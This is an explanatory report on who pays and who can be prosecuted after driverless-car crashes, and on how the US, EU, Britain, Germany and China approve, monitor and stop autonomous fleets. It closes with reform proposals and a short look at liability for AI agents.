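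Tesla has settled other cases, including one over a driver who died in California in 2023 when his Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a fire engine. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the company settled confidentially before trial, after a judge found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a fraudulent misrepresentation claim to proceed. Settlements pay victims sooner but leave other courts without a ruling to follow.

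### Suits against robotaxi companies

Companies have settled some injury claims over self-driving vehicles. In 2017, a Cruise test car knocked down Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist, in San Francisco. He sued General Motors for negligence, and they settled in 2018. Cruise also settled with the pedestrian its robotaxi dragged in 2023.

In June 2025, cyclist Jenifer Hanki sued Waymo in San Francisco. She alleges that a passenger opened the door of a stopped Waymo into her path, and that the car's system for warning passengers about approaching cyclists failed. A human taxi driver can choose a safer place to stop and tell a passenger to wait. If Hanki's account is right, a court would have to decide how much responsibility for those tasks Waymo took on when it removed the driver, and how much blame belongs to the passenger.

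An injured passenger may be unable to sue in court, because ride-hailing companies' terms commonly require disputes to go to private arbitration, where a paid arbitrator decides instead of a judge and jury. In 2024 a New Jersey appeals court enforced such a requirement against a couple badly hurt in an Uber with a human driver. Their daughter had accepted the terms on the family's account while ordering food.

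The road worker has not agreed to arbitration, so she can sue unless she has used the taxi company's app before and a court reads the arbitration clause very broadly. Arbitration therefore mostly affects riders. It can be quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, but the hearings are private, so evidence of a flaw found in one rider's case may not reach the next victim or the press. This matters more when a whole fleet shares the flaw.

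### Britain: the insurer pays first

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the worker claims from the taxi's insurer. She has to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but she doesn't need to prove a defect or find out who was careless. The insurer pays her and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the software's developer or the contractor. If she contributed to the accident, a court could reduce her award.

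This leaves the expensive argument about software to the companies, which can afford experts. Arguments can still arise at the first stage. If a child runs out in front of a car that drives perfectly, for example, it is unclear whether the car has "caused" the accident. The Act also applies only to vehicles the government has recognised as self-driving.

The insurer's claim may be harder to win than the worker's. Britain's strict product liability rules date from 1987, and lawyers disagree about whether software on its own is a product. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the Law Commission opened a consultation in October 2026 on treating software and AI systems as products. It expects to report in late 2027, after which the government would decide whether to legislate.

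### Germany: the keeper and the technical supervisor

Under German road traffic law, a vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries from its operation without proof of fault. The keeper is the person or company that runs the vehicle and bears its costs. Here that is the taxi company, and its compulsory insurance would pay the worker. The only exception is force majeure, such as an extraordinary natural event. Liability under this rule is capped at €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident involving an autonomous vehicle, twice the ordinary limit.

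A 2021 amendment added a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously. If the supervisor carelessly approved the taxi's proposed path around an obstacle and into the closed lane, the worker could claim against the supervisor as well. The keeper has to insure the supervisor against such claims. The supervisor's mistake would rarely change what the worker receives, but it could matter to prosecutors.

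German law had always treated cars as dangerous enough to justify liability without fault, so it needed little change to cover driverless cars. Its weakness is that the keeper pays even when only the developer could have prevented the crash. A company that runs its own software can't pass the cost on, but a small bus operator using someone else's driving system would have to bring a product liability claim to recover the money.

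### The EU's new rules on defective products

Such claims are becoming easier across the European Union. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product. A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so a robotaxi developer can't avoid the rules by keeping its cars instead of selling them.

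The worker still has to prove a defect, her injury and the link between them, but she doesn't have to prove carelessness. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the car was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction hurt her in ordinary use. It also presumes a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she has shown that a defect is likely. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

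Several provisions fit a fleet with changing software:

- The company can't escape by proving that the defect arose after the car entered service if the cause was an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety.
- It can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but the relevant knowledge includes what became available while it still controlled the software. After a similar incident a few months earlier, that defence would be very hard to use.
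- A court can consider an earlier recall. A later and better version of the software is not enough by itself to prove that the old one was defective.
- The company pays in full even if someone else's mistake contributed, and it can't exclude its liability by contract.

If a European court had made the same findings in Benavides under the directive, the last rule would have kept McGee's fault from reducing what Tesla owed the plaintiffs, and Tesla would have had to recover his share from him. The plaintiffs would probably still have received much less overall, because European awards for pain are usually lower and punitive damages are rare.

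A taxi already in service on 8 December stays under the old rules. A later software update could bring the taxi under the new rules if the update counts as a substantial modification. This generally means an unforeseen change to the car's performance or purpose that adds a hazard or raises the risk. Developers release updates often, so courts will probably have to decide which ones are routine maintenance.

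Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and most were late in preparing. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and that twelve countries had drafts. Seven others, including France, had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany, one of the twelve with drafts, published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), bringing the total to at least four of the 27 member states. The Netherlands and Slovakia were close to finishing and may have done so since.

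A missed deadline hurts victims because a person generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company. In Spain, for example, the worker would have to use existing national law, which judges would interpret in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allowed.

National versions also differ. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that Finland and Sweden propose to help claimants who have difficulty proving a defect, without requiring the difficulty to be "excessive". German courts will be able to order suppliers and authorities, as well as the defendant, to disclose evidence. An independent expert can examine source code or training data first, so the injured person's side doesn't immediately see trade secrets. This could make a claim over a neural network much more realistic, though someone still has to pay for the analysis.

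| Rules | Who pays the worker | What she has to prove | Effect of the contractor's 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| US negligence | The taxi company | The company was careless | In Florida, the company pays only $480,000 |
| US product defect | The taxi company, as manufacturer | The design was defective | In Florida, the company pays only $480,000 |
| Britain, 2018 Act | The car's insurer | The self-driving car caused the accident | The insurer pays in full, then claims the share back |
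| German road traffic law | The keeper and its insurer | The car's operation injured her | The keeper pays in full, then claims the share back |
| EU directive | The taxi company, as manufacturer | A defect caused the injury, with help from presumptions | The company pays in full, then claims the share back |

### Whom prosecutors could charge

Prosecutors usually look first at the driver, but a driverless taxi doesn't have one. After the Tempe crash, they charged only Uber's safety driver. Without a safety driver, American prosecutors would have to show that the company or one of its managers was criminally negligent or reckless, which takes far more than a poor engineering decision. The criminal case against Cruise was about a false report to investigators, and no court convicted the company over how its car drove.

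Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a similar distinction. The person in the driver's seat of an approved car, called the "user-in-charge", is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The immunity ends if the car gives the user proper warning to take over and the user doesn't. Passengers in a driverless taxi are not in charge of the car, so there is no reason to hold them legally responsible for its driving.

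The Act mainly gives regulators power to fine the company, restrict its approval or order it to put things right. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, overstates this when it describes the developer as directly liable for such driving offences. Prosecutors can charge the company, and sometimes a responsible manager, for withholding safety information from the authorities or giving them false information. The offence is more serious if someone then dies or is seriously injured. If the taxi company had hidden the earlier work-zone incident, its managers could face prosecution, but if it had reported everything honestly and the update failed, they probably would not.

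German prosecutors can charge individuals but not companies, although authorities can fine companies. As in Tempe, the person closest to the final mistake is the easiest to prosecute. The technical supervisor who approved a path into the closed lane could be charged with negligently causing injury, while the people who designed a confusing request screen would be harder to prosecute.

### Proposals for reform

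American scholars have proposed several ways to avoid a fight over source code after every crash. They disagree mainly about whether the worker should have to show that anything went wrong.

In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Mark Geistfeld of New York University argues that a court can use a fleet's overall safety record to judge whether its driving system is reasonably safe, because the same system runs every vehicle. The court would not have to examine each crash from scratch. A company that had tested its system properly and warned buyers about the remaining risk would be liable mainly for malfunctions, such as coding errors and hardware failures. This would make liability predictable and give developers a reason to improve the whole fleet.

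The road worker might get nothing under this proposal. A fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would look reasonably safe even if it regularly entered closed lanes, because work zones barely affect the average. She could argue that the error was a malfunction, but a malfunction is hard to distinguish from a limit of the design when the software has learned from examples. Courts could deal with this by requiring the company to supply the fleet's record in work zones as well as its overall record.

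In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin propose a fund, financed by manufacturers, to compensate anyone whose injury arises from the operation of a highly automated vehicle, whether or not the vehicle was defective. Claims on the fund would replace most lawsuits. Abraham and Rabin reason that keeping a system built around drivers' mistakes makes little sense once few people drive, and that manufacturers are best placed to make the cars safer.

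The cost looks manageable. Waymo's fleet drives about 200 million miles a year with 0.68 injury crashes per million miles, or about 136 a year. If a fund paid an average of $100,000 for each, the bill would be $13.6 million, or about 7 cents a mile. But the proposal would begin only when these vehicles made up a quarter of all registered vehicles, which is tens of millions of cars in the United States, so it would not help today's victims. A fund would also need a rule for crashes caused by other drivers, such as the many in which a human driver hits a stationary Waymo. Otherwise, manufacturers would pay for other people's carelessness. And without lawsuits, the public would lose one way to find out what a company knew.

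David Vladeck's *Machines Without Principals* (2014) concentrates on crashes that nobody can explain. He proposes holding the companies that built the car liable without proof of fault and treating them as a common enterprise, so that the victim needn't work out whether the sensor maker, the carmaker or the software developer was to blame. He argues that an innocent person shouldn't bear the loss when the companies can spread it among their customers. A sensor supplier could have to pay for a planning error it couldn't have prevented, though contracts between the companies could correct that. The EU directive is already close to this proposal, because a victim can recover the full amount from any one of several liable companies.

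William Widen and Philip Koopman propose keeping negligence and applying it to the software. The law would recognise a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a human driver, and hold the manufacturer responsible when the computer drives negligently. A jury would consider what a careful person would have done on seeing the cones. The worker would need video of the crash and the car's basic logs, but not an expert on neural networks, so even the claim for a broken wrist would be worth bringing.

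Holding a computer driver to the standard of a careful human driver seems the most practical change for the United States, because courts and insurers already know how to judge driving. It would still leave some victims without compensation. If a careful human couldn't have avoided a crash, the computer driver would not be negligent, even if better software could have avoided it. Widen and Koopman would keep product liability claims alongside the new duty, so a victim could still bring one of these harder cases when the injury was serious enough to justify the cost.

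### Does liability prevent shared failures?

In theory, a company that pays for all the harm it causes will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Suppose a software release has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that would injure 50 people before anyone corrected it, at a cost of $600,000 per injury. The expected harm is $300,000, so a $200,000 test that would catch the flaw is worth paying for.

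If only half of the victims manage to prove their claims, the company expects to pay $150,000 and saves money by skipping the test. The legal scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell gave the standard correction in *Punitive Damages* (1998):

damages per successful claim = harm ÷ probability that the company has to pay

If a company had a 50% chance of being held liable, each successful claimant would receive $1.2 million. This is an argument for punitive damages when companies often escape liability, but courts seldom know that chance. It does not clearly support the figure in Benavides, because the jury also aimed to punish.

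The calculation depends on someone at the company knowing about the 1%. Liability can make engineers search more widely for dangers, but it can't make them test for one they haven't imagined. It also doesn't penalize near misses. The 26 wrongful passes of school buses counted in Austin and Atlanta by December 2025 injured no one, so nobody could claim damages, however clear the danger. Courts are also slow. More than six years passed between the crash in Key Largo and the verdict, and a driverless fleet's software changes many times in that period.

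Liability gives a company a stronger reason to act on flaws it already knows about. After the first work-zone incident, a second one exposes the company to claims from every injured worker, supported by much of the same evidence, and perhaps to punitive damages. The company in the road worker's case would therefore have had a strong financial motive to keep its cars away from closures until it could show that the update worked.

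Unless the premium reflects the risk, insurance weakens the motive to prevent crashes, because the insurer pays the damages. Insurers can raise the premium when claims across a fleet increase, but a flaw that hasn't yet caused a claim won't appear in their records. Insurers also rely on most losses being independent of one another. Fifty similar injuries in one week from one software release could cost as much as an ordinary year of claims. An insurer would therefore want a high premium, a limit on its payments or information about the software before its release. Demanding that information could prevent more harm than having to pay damages would.

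### Reusing the scheme for AI agents

The brief from Interface proposes extending the British approach to AI agents. It sorts agents into five levels of autonomy. At the two lowest, the user oversees narrow tasks and remains mostly liable. At the next two, responsibility starts to shift to the developer and the companies that integrate the agent into their products. At the fifth, the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, and the developer carries more of the liability. Interface also suggests keeping records of what each agent did and having insurance that pays victims first, as in Britain.

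The principle is sound, because a person who can't control a system shouldn't bear the blame for it. The records would be useful too, since victims of an AI agent may not know that one was involved. The levels are less convincing, because the British Acts use a single threshold rather than shifting responsibility gradually from level to level. The threshold is whether the car drives itself without anyone monitoring it. The government decides in advance which vehicles meet it, but nobody approves AI agents in this way.

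An agent's level can also change with its settings. A travel agent program that asks before each purchase is under close supervision, but it needs almost none once the user lets it spend up to $2,000 without asking. Liability could therefore shift from the user to the developer when the user changes that setting. A developer could keep liability on users by making them approve every step, knowing that most will soon approve without reading. Drivers who supervise Level 2 cars can become inattentive in the same way, and the jury in Benavides made Tesla pay a third of the compensation even though the driver was formally in charge. Courts should be equally free to look past an agent's official level when they assign liability.

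Car insurance is also harder to copy for AI agents. A car's insurer can be traced through its number plate, and insurers have long records of crashes per mile. Agents have no equivalent of either, and a flaw in one widely used model could produce claims from millions of users at once. Motor insurance mainly covers injuries and damaged property, whereas an agent is more likely to lose someone money or a job opportunity. The EU directive will cover agents as software, but only for death, injury, damaged property and the loss or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. A family could claim if an agent deleted their photographs, but not if it spent their savings on the wrong flights.

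## How governments approve, monitor and stop driverless vehicles

Liability law mostly takes effect after someone is hurt. Governments can act earlier by deciding which vehicles may drive themselves, what their operators must report and when a fleet has to stop. Federal law in the United States largely lets manufacturers decide which vehicles may drive themselves, while California, the European Union, Britain and China require an authority to approve them first.

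| | Who approves | When | Does an authority see the safety case? | What companies report | Who can stop a fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | The manufacturer, unless it needs an exemption | NHTSA checks afterwards | Only if it asks; no rule requires one | Crashes above set thresholds, and safety defects | NHTSA, through a recall or by withdrawing an exemption |
| California | The DMV for driving, the Public Utilities Commission for passenger services | Before | Yes, according to drafts of the 2026 rules | Collisions, mileage and other operating data | Either agency, by suspending a permit; the DMV can also restrict driving |
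| European Union | A national approval authority | Before | Yes, in the technical file | Serious safety incidents, plus regular reports | The approval authority, or a national government on its own roads |
| Britain | The transport secretary | Before | Expected in the full scheme, due in 2027 | Safety information set by regulations | The government, by suspending or changing an authorisation |
| China | The industry ministry for car models, cities for taxi services | Before | Authorities review safety plans in pilot schemes | Accidents and operating data, under local rules | The ministry or the city |

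### Self-certification in the United States

An American manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and can then sell it without NHTSA's approval. The standards set requirements for equipment, such as how quickly the brakes must stop a car, but not for how well software drives.

In June 2026, NHTSA proposed a brake rule that would let a car designed never to have a human driver omit the brake pedal, provided it still stops within the required distance. A car could meet this standard and still drive into a work zone by braking too late or not at all. The proposal treats the timing of braking as "an independent question", as quoted in the law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

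NHTSA learns about driving errors mainly through the crash-reporting order it issued in 2021. Since June 2025, companies have had five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer have to report a driverless car's minor crashes if the property damage is below $1,000. The law firm Covington considers the changes modest. The order still leads to investigations, including the one into Avride's 16 crashes.

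The order has two larger gaps, which existed before 2025. It doesn't require companies to report mileage, so its data can't be used to calculate a crash rate. It also covers only crashes, so a company doesn't have to report a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA opened its school bus investigation after a news report.

When NHTSA finds a safety defect, the company usually agrees to a recall. If it refuses, the agency has to hear its arguments, issue a formal decision and perhaps defend it in court. Pressure can work faster than this process. In July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency services. Zoox then recalled its 105 vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for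 paid robotaxis without human controls*.

### Two cars without steering wheels

Zoox and Tesla both make robotaxis with no steering wheel or pedals, but they have taken different routes through the federal system.

Zoox first self-certified its vehicles, and in 2022 NHTSA began investigating whether they met the standards. In a letter to the agency, Zoox maintained that it had certified them in good faith under a "reasonable and logical reading" of the rules. But it acknowledged NHTSA's position that the standards require certain hand and foot controls, windscreen wipers and mirrors even in a self-driving car.

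In 2025 NHTSA let Zoox operate its vehicles for demonstrations, which effectively closed the investigation, Just Auto reported. NHTSA barred the company from charging for rides. Zoox also had to remove or cover every statement that the vehicles complied with federal standards, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation.

Zoox needed a second exemption to charge fares. NHTSA (2025) announced in September 2025 that it had received the application, and NHTSA (2026) invited public comments until 10 April. The agency received more than a hundred comments. Disability groups and Mothers Against Drunk Driving supported the application, while trade unions opposed it.

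NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* (2026) exempts Zoox from parts of eight standards from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. The agency had to find that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that complied. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year but can't sell them to the public. It must publish maps of where the vehicles operate, keep its remote operators in the United States, and report crashes and vehicles that stop in inappropriate places.

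The exemption also lets NHTSA supervise the driving. The agency will issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can widen as the software matures, and Morrison said the agency could withdraw the exemption over major safety problems. Zoox has something close to a federal driving permit, which other American driverless fleets don't need. Zoox still needs state approval where state law requires it, which in California means permits from both state agencies, as Levin explains in *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides*.

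Tesla certified its Cybercab itself and began commercial service with a few cars in Austin on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit query covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine the data behind the certification and how much Tesla relied on its own decision that some federal safety standards don't apply to the car.

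Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, has said the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year wouldn't apply to the Cybercab. Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* reports that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety sees no reasonable interpretation under which the car complies. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, thinks the agency made clear through the Zoox case that it expects developers to apply for an exemption. She told Ars Technica that the investigation probably meant NHTSA was "super frustrated with Tesla" (quoted in Bode, 2026, *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*).

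NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 6 November that Tesla had answered, but that the public version of its reply contained no information. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Tesla has a better legal argument than Zoox had in 2022. NHTSA has not announced a decision.

So far, Tesla's approach has been faster. Zoox waited ten months between NHTSA's notice of its application and the exemption, while Tesla had more than 750 Cybercabs on the Texas register by mid-November. But if NHTSA rejects Tesla's certification, the company could face a recall that a software update could not resolve, because the car has no place for a steering wheel. Texas could also suspend Tesla's authorisation, because state law requires driverless cars to comply with federal standards.

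Even then, an exemption might help Tesla, because in July NHTSA issued an interim rule that allows exemptions to cover vehicles built before the exemption takes effect. The annual cap would still apply.

### Federal standards still in draft

NHTSA is rewriting the equipment standards that block such cars. Its proposals cover gear displays, windscreens, tyre labels and brakes, and it plans more for controls, lights, mirrors, stability control and sun visors. These include seven of the eight standards from which Zoox needed an exemption, all except the one on window glass. NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once the work is complete, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Morrison said the agency would "absolutely" consider dropping the steering-wheel requirement, according to Claims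 Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026).

These changes would remove obstacles but would not test how the cars drive. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that NHTSA is also working on requirements for behaviour on the road. Morrison expects the first such standards by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029.

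That schedule looks tight. The agency is relying partly on a $5 million research consortium with an SAE affiliate, which is due to run for three years from July 2026 and so would finish after the administration's term ends. Federal law also requires safety standards to be objective, which in practice means that different testers should get the same result. That is easy to achieve when measuring stopping distance but hard when judging whether a vehicle responds correctly to a police officer directing traffic. A 2025 executive order also requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for each new rule.

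In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, the nearest thing it had to a federal review of driving software. The voluntary programme, proposed in the last days of the Biden administration, would have offered companies easier exemptions in return for more oversight, including independent assessments. Industry comments suggested that few companies would join, and safety advocates doubted that a voluntary programme could do enough.

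### What the SELF DRIVE bill would change

Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would require a safety case for every version of a driving system. The case would have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and explain how the car detects pedestrians, school buses and emergency vehicles, obeys traffic law and reaches a safe stop. NHTSA would have to write this requirement into a safety standard by 30 September 2027.

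The agency would see a safety case only if it asked for one, and the bill as introduced doesn't require the agency to approve the case before the cars go on sale. Consumer Reports objects that manufacturers could certify their own safety claims without independent verification. A company would at least have to write its safety case before launch, so investigators could later compare its claims with what happened. This would improve on current law but do little to stop a company from launching cars with a weak safety case.

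The bill would also no longer require manual controls in cars that only software can drive. Instead, these cars would need to give passengers a way to order a safe stop and to get out once the car has stopped.

Under the bill, states could no longer enforce laws that block the manufacture or sale of a driving system with the required safety case, or some of their crash-reporting rules, according to the summary site PolicyRisk. They would keep control of traffic, registration, inspection and insurance, and injured people could still sue. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* quotes Adam Raviv, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, who wrote that an earlier draft would slice the patchwork of state rules "to tatters".

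It isn't clear what would happen to California's freeway restriction on Waymo. The state could defend it as a traffic rule, while Waymo could argue that it is a state judgement on the performance of a system that federal law already covers, and a court would probably have to decide.

The bill is still pending in Congress. A House subcommittee voted 12 to 11 on 10 February to forward it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee, according to BillTrack50. Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* mistakenly attributes that vote to the full committee. The committee later passed parts of its own transport legislation without any major provisions on autonomous vehicles, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles*. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in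 early January 2027.

Driverless trucks have a better chance of getting a federal framework. In May, the House transport committee voted 62 to 2 to approve the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill. It would give the transport department two years to write a standard for driverless trucks, again based on a safety case that the manufacturer certifies. The case would have to show that the truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver, while the SELF DRIVE bill requires only the absence of unreasonable risk. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* points out that nothing would change on the road until the standard existed.

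After the Democrats won the House in November, campaigners asked the party to abandon the transport bill, partly because they fear a rapid rollout of untested vehicles. Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the committee, said he would not start from scratch (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

### How California can stop a fleet

In California, a company needs separate DMV permits to test autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, test them without one, and deploy them. To carry paying passengers, it also needs a permit from the Public Utilities Commission.

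Until recently, the DMV's main formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a permit. In August 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine, the department had to ask the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. Rules the DMV adopted in April 2026 let it impose narrower limits itself, such as on where, when or in what weather a fleet drives. The rules also allow heavy driverless trucks in the state.

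The DMV used this power in November, when it barred Waymo from freeways but not from surface streets. A regulator that can only shut down a whole service may hesitate to do so over a problem that affects a small part of it, so the narrower power probably makes regulators more likely to act.

Waymo must show that it has "taken effective corrective actions" before the California DMV lifts its freeway restriction, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that the order also stops the company from testing on the state's freeways. Its evidence must therefore come from simulation, test tracks and freeways in other states, where road works may look different. If the DMV later allowed tests with a safety driver, it would get better evidence, but at some risk to road workers.

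California has also changed what police can do about traffic violations by driverless cars. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because the car had no driver. Since July 2026, officers have been able to issue the company a notice of noncompliance, which isn't a fine but which the company has to pass on to the DMV. These notices are mainly useful as a record of dangerous driving that hurt nobody, which the federal crash order doesn't cover.

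Texas requires much less. Since May 2026, companies have needed state authorisation to run driverless cars commercially, but they get it largely by declaring that they meet the legal requirements. The state can suspend the authorisation if the cars endanger the public.

### Type approval in Europe and at the United Nations

In the European Union, an authority must approve a vehicle's design before anyone sells or uses the vehicle. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, in force since 2022, applies this requirement to fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer submits a technical file that explains the driving system and the evidence for its safety. The approval authority, usually with help from a testing organisation, examines the file, tests the vehicle and audits the manufacturer's safety management system (its procedures for finding and controlling hazards). After approval, the manufacturer must report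 serious safety incidents and send regular reports.

One approval is valid throughout the EU, but each country decides where the vehicles may operate. Germany, for example, requires separate permission for each operating area. The 2022 regulation limited approvals to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. The European Commission said in 2025 that it would relax this limit in stages.

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum that writes international vehicle rules approved a global regulation on automated driving systems. The United States, China, the EU, Japan, Canada and Britain supported it. Like the EU's existing rules, the regulation combines audits, tests and monitoring.

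The vote didn't change American law. NHTSA would have to write its own rule based on the regulation, and hasn't said how much it would adopt. The agency would also have to fit an audit, which depends on an assessor's judgement, into a system built on objective tests and self-certification.

### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to have government authorisation. A company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and a service with nobody in charge inside the car also needs a licensed operator. Government inspectors will be able to investigate incidents without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does.

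Most of this isn't yet in operation. The government expects the full scheme to be ready in the second half of 2027. It brought forward a separate permit scheme for taxis and buses so that pilots without a safety driver could start from spring 2026. These permits last up to five years, and a taxi service needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. This means a city can refuse a robotaxi service, which cities in California can't do.

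China divides approval between national and local government. The industry ministry approves car models, and in December 2025 it cleared its first two Level 3 cars for use on designated roads in Beijing and Chongqing. Cities license robotaxis in stages, usually starting with a safety driver and ending with paid driverless rides. China has also drafted mandatory national safety standards for automated driving systems. Since 2025, carmakers have had to file software updates with the authorities before releasing them, a rule that covers many vehicles besides robotaxis.

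### Approve first or correct later?

Supporters of self-certification argue that waiting for approval leads to more deaths if the new cars are safer than human drivers. Exemptions can be slow to get. Cruise applied for an exemption for its Origin shuttle, which had no steering wheel, and never received it. The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, another bill before Congress, would give NHTSA one year to decide on each application.

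Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how quickly someone would stop a bad fleet. Suppose a company wants to deploy 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year, about as much as a Waymo, and approval takes ten months. If the cars match Waymo's injury record and replace human driving mile for mile, waiting forgoes the chance to avoid about 129 injury crashes. If they instead crash twice as often as human drivers, deploying them at once adds about 16 injury crashes for every month they stay on the road. Immediate deployment reduces injuries on average only if the chance that the fleet is good exceeds

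harm done by a bad fleet ÷ (harm done by a bad fleet + harm avoided by a good fleet)

| Time before someone stops a bad fleet | Chance of a good fleet needed |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 11% |
| 3 months | 27% |
| 10 months | 55% |

A regulator could notice a fleet this bad within a month, because it would have about 32 injury crashes when human drivers would have 16. Flaws such as driving past stopped school buses hardly affect the number of injury crashes, so they can last much longer. The calculation also favors prior approval in one respect, because it assumes the regulator can tell a good fleet from a bad one in advance.

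California approved Waymo's freeway service before the public could use it, but the cars still drove into road works. Regulators work largely from evidence the company supplies, so they can miss the same dangers the company misses.

The permit was more useful after the failure than before it, because the DMV could restrict the cars within days and Waymo now has to prove that they are safe. Under federal law, by contrast, NHTSA usually has to prove that a car is defective or breaks a standard. NHTSA was still reviewing the remedy more than a year after it began investigating Waymo over school buses.

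Requiring prior approval doesn't seem to stop driverless fleets from growing. Waymo's largest fleet is in California, which has some of the strictest rules in the United States, and Baidu built its robotaxi service under China's permits. A slow or unpredictable regulator can hinder growth more than the approval requirement itself.

Requiring full approval of every software release would be a mistake. A ten-month review of Waymo's school bus update, for example, would have left the old flaw in every car during that time. UN rules on software updates offer a compromise. The authority audits how a company manages its updates, and the company applies again only when a change affects something the approval covered. With a neural network, though, it can be hard to predict what a change will affect.

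### Capacity, secrecy and industry influence

Regulators need engineers who can challenge a developer's safety argument, whether they approve vehicles in advance or correct failures afterwards, and those engineers can usually earn more at a developer. A common argument against prior approval is that an understaffed agency will either delay everything or approve applications it hasn't understood. Correcting failures is also hard without expert staff, because NHTSA has to work out whether an update fixed a flaw, often with less access to the software than an approval authority could demand before launch.

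People also disagree about what a regulator should check. Marc Scribner of the Reason Foundation thinks fixed performance standards are a poor fit for driverless vehicles, because people don't yet agree on what to measure or how to test it. In Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026), he calls the truck bill's safety cases "a strong step in the right direction". He is right that a premature standard could reward cars for passing an unsuitable test. A safety case adapts better to new designs, but it needs more expert judgement from the regulator, which makes the staffing problem worse.

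Secrecy affects both approaches, though the exemption process made more information public than self-certification did. The public file on Zoox's application includes an owner's manual, a guide for emergency crews and the company's answers to NHTSA's questions, with confidential parts removed. For the Cybercab, the public has only Tesla's declaration and a reply with no content. Source code and security details may deserve protection, but it is harder to see why Tesla should keep secret which safety standards it considers inapplicable, because that is a question about what the law means.

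Companies also help write the rules. An industry group representing Waymo and carmakers pushed for the SELF DRIVE bill despite union resistance, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Tesla and Honda praised the bill. Covington told its readers in mid-2026 that they had "a window of uncommon opportunity for industry to help shape vehicle safety rules".

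Regulators have to work with industry, which has most of the data and expertise, but they risk producing standards that describe what the companies already do. Publishing the evidence behind each requirement would help outsiders notice this, as would paying independent researchers and road-safety groups to take part. The companies' interests also differ. Zoox has accepted a cap and extra reporting, so it has good reason to object if Tesla avoids both.

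### Independent assessors and shared incident data

Independent assessors could give a small agency more expertise without a large permanent staff. In European type approval, authorities already designate testing organisations to do much of the technical work. But the manufacturer usually chooses and pays the organisation, which creates the same conflict of interest as when a developer hires its own auditor. In the Volkswagen diesel scandal, cars passed official emissions tests because their software recognised the test, and the EU later tightened its supervision of testing organisations. The scandal strengthens the case for letting the regulator choose the assessors and keep some tests secret.

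An assessor should also have to publish a summary of what it checked and what it couldn't establish. Otherwise "independently assessed" could mean anything from a review of company procedures to a test of the cars near school buses.

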